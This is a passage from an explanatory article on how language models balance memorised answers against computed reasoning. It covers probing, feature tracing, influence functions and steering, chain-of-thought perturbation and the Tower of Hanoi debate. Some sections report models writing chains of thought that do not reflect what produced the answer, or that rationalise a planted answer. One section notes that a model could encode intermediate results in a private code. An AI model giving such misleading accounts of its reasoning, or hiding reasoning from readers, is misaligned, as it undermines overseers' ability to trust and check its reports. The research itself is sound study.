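| Last layer | about 0% | about 100% |

The network had therefore done at least part of the addition, and the stored answer replaced the result at the end.

The second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data included the facts that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the answer is Helen. Again, some training questions had a wrong name as the answer. A linear classifier could recover the true name from one of the later layers in more than 30% of these cases, compared with 5% for guessing.

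A correct intermediate result might be present in the activations without affecting the answer, so Du and colleagues tested the effect of removing it. They fitted a classifier to identify the person in the middle, here Drew, from the activations. They then deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier was right less than 10% of the time. The deletion made the memorised wrong names much less likely, especially in an early layer. A network that simply looked up a stored wrong name would not need Drew, so this network was using a step of the real deduction to produce the wrong answer it had memorised.

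The deletion did even more harm to correct answers on new questions. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that a memory depends on many cues, so losing one does limited damage. Their tests on addition are consistent with this. They blocked some of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Blocking the heads that read the thousands digits badly damaged answers to new sums but harmed memorised ones less. Blocking those that read the hundreds digits barely affected new sums but noticeably harmed memorised ones. This makes sense because the first digit of a sum depends mostly on the thousands, whereas recognising one sum among 40,000 takes more of its digits.

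Du and colleagues also found individual neurons that had changed. The true answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, and the planted answer was 6108. Before memorisation, one neuron was active whenever a sum fell between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it behaved much as before, except that its activation for this one problem had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When they put the earlier activations back into the network's upper layers, most of the memorised answers disappeared and the network still added new numbers correctly.

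In these networks, a memory is a small correction to a calculation that still takes place, so a model can return a stored answer even to a problem it is able to solve. Slight changes to a question often make a model lose a memorised answer, perhaps because the correction no longer applies and the model returns the calculated result instead.

But planted errors are an unusual kind of contamination. When real test questions leak into training data, they normally come with correct answers, and a network that has stored a correct answer has nothing to override. The networks also had 38,000 correct sums to learn addition from, whereas a difficult competition problem may have only a handful of similar problems in the training data, and then there might be no calculation for the memory to build on. Du and colleagues note that performance on new cases eventually collapses as the share of wrong answers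 grows. They found the same two-stage pattern, however, when they trained a larger network, with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from scratch on the same sums.

### From Dallas to Austin

The developers of a commercial model can also look inside it for intermediate results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have stored a direct link between Dallas, "capital" and Austin, perhaps from a similar sentence in its training data.

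A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, built from 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given text, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature promoted or suppressed the others and the final answer. They then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

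The resulting diagram had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "capital" to a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The two paths met at a group that makes the word "Austin" more likely. The diagram described the replacement model, which only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model.

First they suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged, and the model completed the sentence with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals. Suppressing each group had the effect expected from the diagram.

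They then tried to replace the intermediate step. To find the features for another state, they ran the same analysis on a sentence about Oakland, which is in California. In the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model now answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, even though the sentence still mentioned Dallas. Other swaps worked too, although the features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

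A stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. The model must have a mechanism that takes a state and gives its capital, and the suppression tests show that "Dallas" normally feeds into it through "Texas". This is good evidence that the model completes this sentence in two steps. As in column addition, each step is recalled, and the deduction is the use of one result to select the next.

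Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct use of memory, in connections that ran straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the path through Texas. The swap shows that changing the state can change the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributes when researchers don't intervene.

The evidence also may not apply to other questions. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they published successes. They call these cases "existence proofs" and a biased sample. A question about a more obscure place, or one that appears word for word on thousands of web pages, could depend much more on a direct link, and someone would have to trace that question to find out.

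*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes another example of parallel routes, in which the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the size of the answer while the other works out that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together they give 95. A test designed to show whether a model has memorised its sums or uses the column method taught in school could easily mislead, because the model here does neither.

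### Tracing answers back to training documents

One can also start from the training data and ask which documents made an answer more likely. The ideal experiment would delete one document, train the model again and compare. Since this is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with a formula from statistics called an influence function:

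influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(x, θ) is the model's prediction error on the document, and f(θ) is the log-probability it gives to the answer. Giving the document slightly more weight in training would move the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L, which lowers the error on that document. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training error curves, and so how far the parameters would move. Multiplying by ∇f gives the change in the answer's log-probability, so a score of 1 means that the log-probability rises by 1.

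Even this needs heavy approximation for a model with billions of parameters. Ruis and colleagues tested their approximation on a smaller set of fine-tuning data. When they removed the documents it ranked as most influential and retrained the model, accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random.

They then ranked 5 million documents from the pre-training data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones, for which it wrote out its steps. The mathematics was simple: arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, linear equations, and the slope of the line through two points.

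| Share of questions whose answer appears in the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. The slope of the line through (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents that gave this formula, or computer code for it, ranked among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, because a document about Mount Everest is of little use for answering a question about when a library opened.

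The most serious doubt, which Ruis and colleagues raise themselves, is that they ranked only a sample of the training data, which may have missed rare documents containing the exact answers. They reply that, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained answers to individual steps, and those documents were not among the most influential. This reply is convincing for arithmetic with small numbers. It is weaker for slopes and equations, because a search of part of the sample found answers to only three steps of those problems. For these, their case depends on the highly ranked documents being clearly relevant and on the same documents helping with different questions.

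For the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for recalling a single fact. We would expect the opposite if reasoning draws on a wide range of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it remembers it, but they say the result could also be noise.

These results are good evidence that the two models solved these simple problems by learning a procedure from examples and applying it to other numbers, rather than by looking up the answers. The models still had to remember the procedure, but unlike the rule about James's letters, it works for any two points that don't lie on the same vertical line. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks on which the models were already at least 80% accurate, so they did not test what happens when a familiar procedure doesn't fit. They also expect models to retrieve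 the answer to a reasoning question when that question appears often enough in the training data.

### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

If a model can both recall and compute, it would be useful to have a gauge that shows which it is doing. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, argue that there is something close to one. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hong and colleagues recorded this point at the end of many questions. Some called mainly for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and others mainly for memory, such as "What is the capital city of the USA?" They then subtracted one average from the other:

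r = (average point for reasoning questions) − (average point for memory questions)

In four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a question's position along this direction, r, separated the two groups well. For questions in MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, positions along r also closely matched GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question required, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama3-8B and 0.75 in a Mistral model. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

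Hong and colleagues then shifted the models' activations along r as they answered. Adding a multiple of r to push Llama3-8B towards reasoning raised its GSM8K score from 49.0% to 53.1%. Gemma2-9B gained the most, rising from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro. Many of the other gains were only about one percentage point, and one Mistral score did not change. Pushing the models in the opposite direction helped on most of the memory questions.

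They also picked out 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along r disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Moving them to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. This gain is less impressive than it looks because the set contained only wrong answers, so accuracy could not have fallen.

These experiments show that r affects performance, but they don't yet show that it distinguishes reasoning from recall. The average mathematics problem differs from the average trivia question in topic, vocabulary and length, and r will reflect all of these differences. Only one of the tests compares questions of the same kind. When Hong and colleagues pushed models away from reasoning, scores fell more on GSM-Symbolic, a rewritten version of GSM8K, than on the original questions. A very slight push improved the original scores a little. They conclude that the models had probably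 seen GSM8K and were partly answering from memory. That could be right, but if the rewritten questions are slightly harder, any disturbance might lower scores on them more.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) re-examined the claim with Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. Nabi took 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions and matched the two groups for length, because in a first attempt length alone had identified the group about 96.5% of the time. After matching, length identified the group 64.75% of the time, and a single direction did so 99.75% of the time. A classifier using all 1,024 dimensions did no better, so one direction captures the difference between these two groups.

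But a classifier that used only the words in each question, and nothing from the model, was right 96% of the time. This is a serious problem for treating the direction as a measure of reasoning. A mathematics problem is full of mathematical words even when the model has memorised the answer, so it could score as reasoning when the model is only reciting. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating groups of tasks, not as an axis of reasoning.

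Nabi also compared the model with a version that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A single direction could still separate the two groups almost perfectly in the new version, but the direction had changed. The cosine of the angle between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 across the layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. The two are still far more alike than random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, whose cosine is usually within a few hundredths of zero. But anyone using such a direction as a gauge on a reasoning model would have to measure it again after training.

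Nabi studied one small model and one trained version of it, and did not test whether moving along either direction changes the answers. The results therefore don't refute the gains that Hong and colleagues reported, but they remove most of the reason to think that a model's position on this line shows whether it recalled a particular answer or worked it out.

### Small models, chosen questions and current systems

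The findings that apply best to current models are those that show what a network can do. A network trained only to predict tokens can store an answer and still compute the true one, and it can combine two facts through an intermediate step. One clear case is enough to establish each ability, and much larger models are unlikely to have lost them.

Xie and colleagues made their models memorise by showing them the same puzzles up to 50 times, and Du and colleagues chose how many wrong answers to plant. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how much a commercial model recalls, rather than computes, when someone asks it a mathematics question.

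Larger or more capable models may depend less on memory. GPT-4o-mini generally had lower memorisation scores than Llama3-8B, and the difference that Ruis and colleagues found between factual and mathematical questions was clearer in the larger of their two models. But each comparison involves only two models, all of them now old. A stronger hint comes from OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, which Xie and colleagues tested without any special training. It solved 86% of eight-person puzzles, while no other model they tested solved more than 11%. They had generated the puzzles themselves, so o1 could hardly have memorised the answers.

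Reasoning models also work differently from most of the systems in these experiments. Du and colleagues studied networks that answer without writing any steps, and they point out that models such as OpenAI's o3 may behave differently. Hong and colleagues worked mainly with short answers. The tracing method that found "Texas" took a few hours of human effort for a text of a few dozen words, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it would have to improve the method to trace chains of thought thousands of words long. A model may write in its chain of thought that Dallas is in Texas, which makes the intermediate result easy to find, but someone still has to check whether the answer depends on it.

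## Whether the written reasoning steps produce the answer

To find out whether an answer depends on the written steps, researchers change the steps and see whether the answer changes too. Reading the steps is not enough, because a model can produce the same text in different ways. For example, a model might respond to the question about James's letters by writing that 3 × 2 = 6 pages, 6 × 2 = 12 pages a week and 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year, and then answering 624. It may have used the 12 to get the 624, stored the number 624 and written steps that lead to it, or stored the whole solution, including the steps.

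The simplest change is to delete a step. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that step. But deletion also leaves the model with less text to compute over, so a worse result doesn't show that the meaning of the step mattered. Replacing the steps with meaningless text of the same length removes their content but keeps the amount of computation roughly constant. A researcher can also corrupt a step, for example by changing the 12 to 15. A model that uses the step should then answer 780. One that has stored the answer should still give 624, but so will one that corrects the mistake.

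*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) takes its title from the "aha" that some reasoning models write as if they had had a sudden insight. The researchers slightly change one reasoning step, keeping it grammatical and coherent, and measure how this affects the answer the model gave with its full chain. They do this both with the earlier steps intact and with those steps altered too. They call a step "true thinking" if it has a real effect on the answer and "decorative" if its effect is minimal.

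The second condition matters because reasoning chains often contain redundant steps. Suppose the model reaches 624, then checks it by multiplying six pages by 104 times a year, which also gives 624. Changing the check may not affect the answer while the first calculation is intact. To find out whether the model can use the check, someone has to corrupt the first calculation.

According to Quanta Magazine, between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of the steps barely lowered performance. A reader therefore can't assume that any particular step contributed to the answer. These results are weaker evidence that the models recalled their answers, because the remaining steps did have an effect, and people's working also contains restatements, abandoned ideas and checks that find nothing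 wrong.

### Dots in place of reasoning

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced all the written reasoning steps with dots. They trained a small network on a puzzle where it is given a list of numbers and must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits give 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. One way to solve the puzzle is to write down the sum of every pair and look for a third number that brings every digit position to a multiple of ten.

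On lists of 12 three-digit entries, the network was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is close to guessing. It was right every time when a row of dots came before the answer, even though it had trained for only a fifth as many rounds.

The dots help because each one gives the network another position at which to calculate. The network can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, and a later layer can look for the third number. To check that the dots held partial results, Pfau and colleagues retrained only the trained network's last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

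This skill was hard to learn. Half of the training examples had to spell out the pair sums, which the network can calculate all at once because none depends on another. When the network trained on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71% on slightly longer lists. When the written examples used steps that depended on earlier results, the network almost always failed to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler text on ordinary tests.

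Newer models do gain from filler tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 61% to 70% on a two-step task about the positions of letters. With 50 counting tokens as filler, Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task that involves adding two facts. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the idea that the models use the extra positions to work on the question. These gains are modest, but they mean that a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, so the absence of written steps is not evidence that it recalled its answer.

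### Mazes with the wrong workings

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested steps that have a precise meaning but belong to a different problem. They trained networks from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, most of the networks wrote out a record of A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each stage, A\* explores the cell with the smallest total of steps from the start plus estimated steps to the goal. If the goal is at column 2, row 5, the entry "create 1 4 c1 c2" adds the cell at column 1, row 4 to the list of cells to explore, and shows that it is one step from the start (c1) and at least two from the goal (c2). Since every entry has an exact meaning, a program can check the whole record.

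Some networks trained on swapped records. Each maze came with its own correct path, but with the record of a search through another maze.

| Text before the path in training | Correct paths, familiar kind of maze | Correct paths, unfamiliar cave-like mazes | Valid records among correct paths, familiar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Correct record | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Swapped record | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

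The difference was larger for networks that trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of that kind, the network trained on swapped records found 89.1% of paths, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct records. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. They conclude that networks benefit from consistent text, whether or not it is correct.

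Networks trained on correct records also produced correct paths after invalid records, especially on hard problems. When mazes needed much longer searches than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct paths followed a valid record. In one case, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the random-wall network from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of its correct paths that followed a valid record from 81.1% to 43.4%.

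The comparison between correct and swapped records shows that meaningful steps aren't necessary for this task, but not that a network which writes meaningful steps ignores them. A network trained on swapped records has to learn to disregard their content because it is useless, but a network trained on correct records has no such reason. Testing whether the network trained on correct records uses them would require altering its record while it solves a maze. The reinforcement-learning result is harder to dismiss because a single network became more accurate as its records became less valid.

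### A hint in the chain against a stored answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, made a model's written reasoning and its memory lead to different answers. They used reasoning models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. To plant a false memory, they trained the model further to give a particular wrong option. To interfere with the reasoning, they let the model write it out, added the claim that a reliable expert suggests another option, and had the model answer again.

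Either the hint or the planted memory could change the answer, and they were more effective together when both pointed to the same wrong option. When they pointed to different options, models sometimes followed one and sometimes the other. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output (distillation) followed the hint in 37.8% of these cases and the planted memory in 38.1%, and gave neither answer in the rest. Larger models and models trained by reinforcement learning were less affected by both kinds of interference. All the models were also less affected on mathematics and logic than on other subjects.

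Wang and colleagues then asked the models for an answer after each step of the reasoning. In some cases, the model favoured the planted answer at first but came to favour the correct one as the reasoning continued, which is good evidence that written steps can override a stored answer. In others, the model favoured the planted answer throughout. Some models, especially distilled ones, wrote plausible arguments that looked like deductions of the planted answer, although training had fixed that conclusion in advance.

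The hint is less informative than the planted memory because an expert's opinion isn't a step in a deduction, and a model that follows the hint may just be deferring to authority. Wang and colleagues treat following the hint as a sign that the chain influences the answer, but they also treat resisting it as a sign of strong reasoning. The hint's success rate therefore can't measure how much a model deduces.

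They also alternated reinforcement learning with training that makes the model forget stored answers. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics and logic from 72.5% to 89.1%, compared with 86.9% for reinforcement learning alone. The small extra gain is consistent with their view that models can earn rewards by recalling answers and so learn less about reasoning.

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* put the answer in the prompt instead. Its 158 questions are familiar ones with small edits that make the old answer wrong.

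| What the prompt supplied besides the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.2% |
| Correct reasoning, without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5% |
| Correct answer | 84.8% |
| Correct answer with the wrong reasoning | 56.6% |
| Wrong answer with the correct reasoning | 41.4% |

The researchers conclude that the models' memory is tied more to answers than to reasoning. But a model that copies an answer from the prompt hasn't recalled it from training, and the researchers call the set-up artificial. Reasoning without the answer also raised accuracy by about 18 points. A written solution can easily leave out the main thing that produced it, since the models explicitly cited the supplied answer in only about 20% of their responses, even though it had raised their accuracy by more than 56 points.

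### Familiar phrases inside a chain

A model may also recall some parts of a chain and work out others. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for recall in individual tokens from OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public and searchable. For each token, they took the model's 20 most likely choices and measured how closely their ranking by probability matched their ranking by frequency in the training text. They measured frequency in three ways, by counting how often each choice follows the words just before it, appears with important words earlier in the response, or appears with important words in the question.

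In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The number's match with the words just before it was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for earlier parts of the response and 0.03 for the question. The model seems to have written a common phrase instead of counting.

For ordinary school mathematics problems, the words just before a wrong token gave the strongest match in 67% of cases. This doesn't mean that memorisation caused 67% of the errors, because one of the three scores is always the highest, and three equally strong influences would each come first about a third of the time. Common phrases are also often correct, and any model that writes fluent English will tend to prefer them. The scores are still somewhat informative about mistakes. In faulty steps, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31% of the time, compared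 with 14% for a random token.

High scores were associated with correct steps on ordinary problems and incorrect steps on unusual ones, such as problems in base 2. We would expect this if the model used familiar patterns on both kinds of problem but the patterns fit only the ordinary ones. Writing out steps can also interfere with useful recall. OLMo 2 capitalised 87.5% of well-known book titles correctly when it answered directly, but only 26.7% when it used a chain of thought.

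### Reasoning as approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's account of reasoning models fits many of these results. In his view, a reasoning model mostly does approximate retrieval, meaning that it assembles an answer from learned examples that resemble what the question calls for. The chain of thought adds text that makes the model more likely to retrieve useful material, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. The words may help more if they are related to the answer, but they don't have to describe a deduction.

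*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could produce such a system. Because reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, the model learns from an outside program's checks and gradually gets better at producing answers that pass them, which it can do without learning a general procedure. That would help explain why reasoning models have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the results, and why the maze network improved while its records got worse. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the intermediate text helps the model, but they object to users reading it as a logical derivation of the answer.

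The best evidence that reasoning chains can work this way comes from questions that need no deduction. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that preceded it in the source, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions.

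GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them directly. When models trained for reasoning wrote a chain of thought first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that inference could explain some of this difference, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. But the questions are so simple that improved recall is the more natural explanation.

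To study how reasoning chains help, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (*Thinking to Recall*, 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence. The model's own chains still did better, particularly when it had many attempts at each question, and very long runs of the sentence were counterproductive.

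Related facts helped more than filler of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it answered directly, but the right one, Birendra, after listing the earlier kings. Chains with only true facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question.

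These experiments show that a chain of thought can help a model remember. They can't show that this is all it does in mathematics, because the factual questions required no deduction. The retrieval account also becomes hard to test if the retrieved pieces can be as small as the single-digit sums used in column addition, because combining those sums is still deduction. Retrieval is an alternative to reasoning only if models retrieve large patterns or combine small ones unreliably, so new mathematical proofs are an important test of the account.

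### Problems that need steps in sequence

For some problems, meaningless filler can't replace a chain of thought. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person would normally write down the order after each instruction and apply the next instruction to it.

Pfau and colleagues explain why dots are not enough, drawing on earlier theorems about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For an input of length n, one pass through a transformer can be reproduced by a circuit of fixed depth whose number of gates grows only as a power of n. Adding dots makes the circuit wider but no deeper, and if the number of dots also grows only as a power of n, so does the number of gates. The problems that such circuits can solve belong to a class called TC⁰. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory,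 tracking a list of rearrangements of five objects lies outside this class, so no fixed transformer can do it for lists of every length, with or without dots.

Written steps remove this limit because the model can read back the order of the cups before it applies the next instruction. For a model to solve such problems at every length, its written steps would have to contain intermediate results.

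The model wouldn't have to write those results in a form people can read. It could record the order of the cups in a private code, or in words that seem to be about something else. William Merrill, who worked on the dots experiment, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a chain of thought will be meaningful. This fits much of what Kambhampati and colleagues argue, because they don't deny that the text may serve a purpose for the model.

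The theorem doesn't contradict the maze results either. It concerns inputs that grow without limit, and every maze had the same 30 × 30 grid. For the same reason, it can't show that a model needs its written steps for a school problem with four operations.

Mistakes that carry through a chain offer more direct evidence about such problems. In an example from Li and colleagues, a hunter kills 10 wolves and 15 cougars one night. The next day he kills 12 cougars and three times as many wolves as cougars, or 36. The model wrote 3 × 3 = 9 wolves, added the 12 cougars to get 21, and added the previous night's 25 to get 46. The correct total is 73. A model is unlikely to have stored 46 as the answer to this problem, and 46 follows exactly from the mistaken 9, so the simplest explanation is that the later steps used that result.

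### What a chain of thought can reveal about recall

Whether a written chain is correct doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or calculated it. A model can store a worked solution as well as a final number, and a model that writes an irrelevant or invalid chain may still have calculated the answer without writing the calculation down.

Changing a step and checking whether the answer changes is more informative. If the model answers 780 after someone changes James's 12 pages a week to 15, it has multiplied the new number by 52 instead of repeating a stored 624. That is evidence for one step of deduction. It doesn't show whether the model derived the multiplication by 52 or recalled a pattern for questions of this kind. Testing that requires a change to the question, such as the photocopied letters. If the model still answers 624, it may have recalled the answer, calculated it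 internally or corrected the altered step. Distinguishing these may require looking inside the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Dallas and Texas.

Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right does not need to know whether the written steps produced it, provided the written solution is complete enough to check. A valid derivation supports its conclusion even if the model memorised every line.

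## The Tower of Hanoi and the build-up of small errors

A written derivation supports its conclusion only if every line is right, and getting every line right is harder in a longer derivation. Researchers often study this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which n disks are stacked on the first of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

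Before the largest disk can move, the n − 1 disks above it have to move to the middle peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the others move on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves needed for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

The individual moves stay easy. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk makes every second move and always travels round the pegs in the same direction. For each move in between, there is only one legal option that doesn't move the smallest disk. The puzzle therefore mostly tests whether a model can keep following a simple rule.

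### Four puzzles and a fall to zero

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models from several companies on four puzzles whose size they could vary. The researchers worked at Apple, and some of them had also written *GSM-Symbolic*. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used:

- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding forward into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
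- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks to match a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

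On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote much less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

Models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but close to the point of collapse the chains unexpectedly became shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. On small puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles it tended to find the right solution late, and on large ones it never found it.

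Shojaee and colleagues then put a step-by-step algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. The result was the same for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, which weakens the objection that the algorithm didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi because the models had already learned how to solve it.

A later experiment in *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) suggests why. When OpenAI's o4-mini had to write out the board after every move in Checker Jumping, it usually chose the right move but then copied the board wrongly. Instructions for choosing a move don't prevent copying mistakes.

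### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the answers in the experiment were long rather than hard. A model needs about ten tokens to write a move, so the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. Models sometimes write that they are stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

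The limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they ended their answers early. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made wrong moves long before the end, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They have since dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

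Writing the program is also weak evidence of reasoning. It is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that it is probably in the models' training data, so a model that writes it may just be remembering it. Writing it does show that the model has the method available, which makes the failure to carry out the method more interesting.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of answer length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

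This is good evidence that the length of a single answer was not the main problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the larger puzzles. That doesn't follow, because a solution of 255 moves has 255 chances to go wrong, however many requests it takes.

The objection to River Crossing is more serious. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. They removed these cases and noted that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggested this may be because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so Claude had fewer examples to memorise.

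The results of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues fit this explanation badly. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four, which can require 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few valid solutions and a small mistake rules them out. A puzzle with 100 pairs must be at least as rare on the web as one with five, so how tightly the rules restrict the solver probably matters more here than how often the model has seen the puzzle. They didn't test Claude, so the comparison with it is indirect.

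### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue", but that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati thinks the Apple experiment exposed a limit on how many steps a model's training enables it to follow. Newer models have raised this limit, but unevenly.

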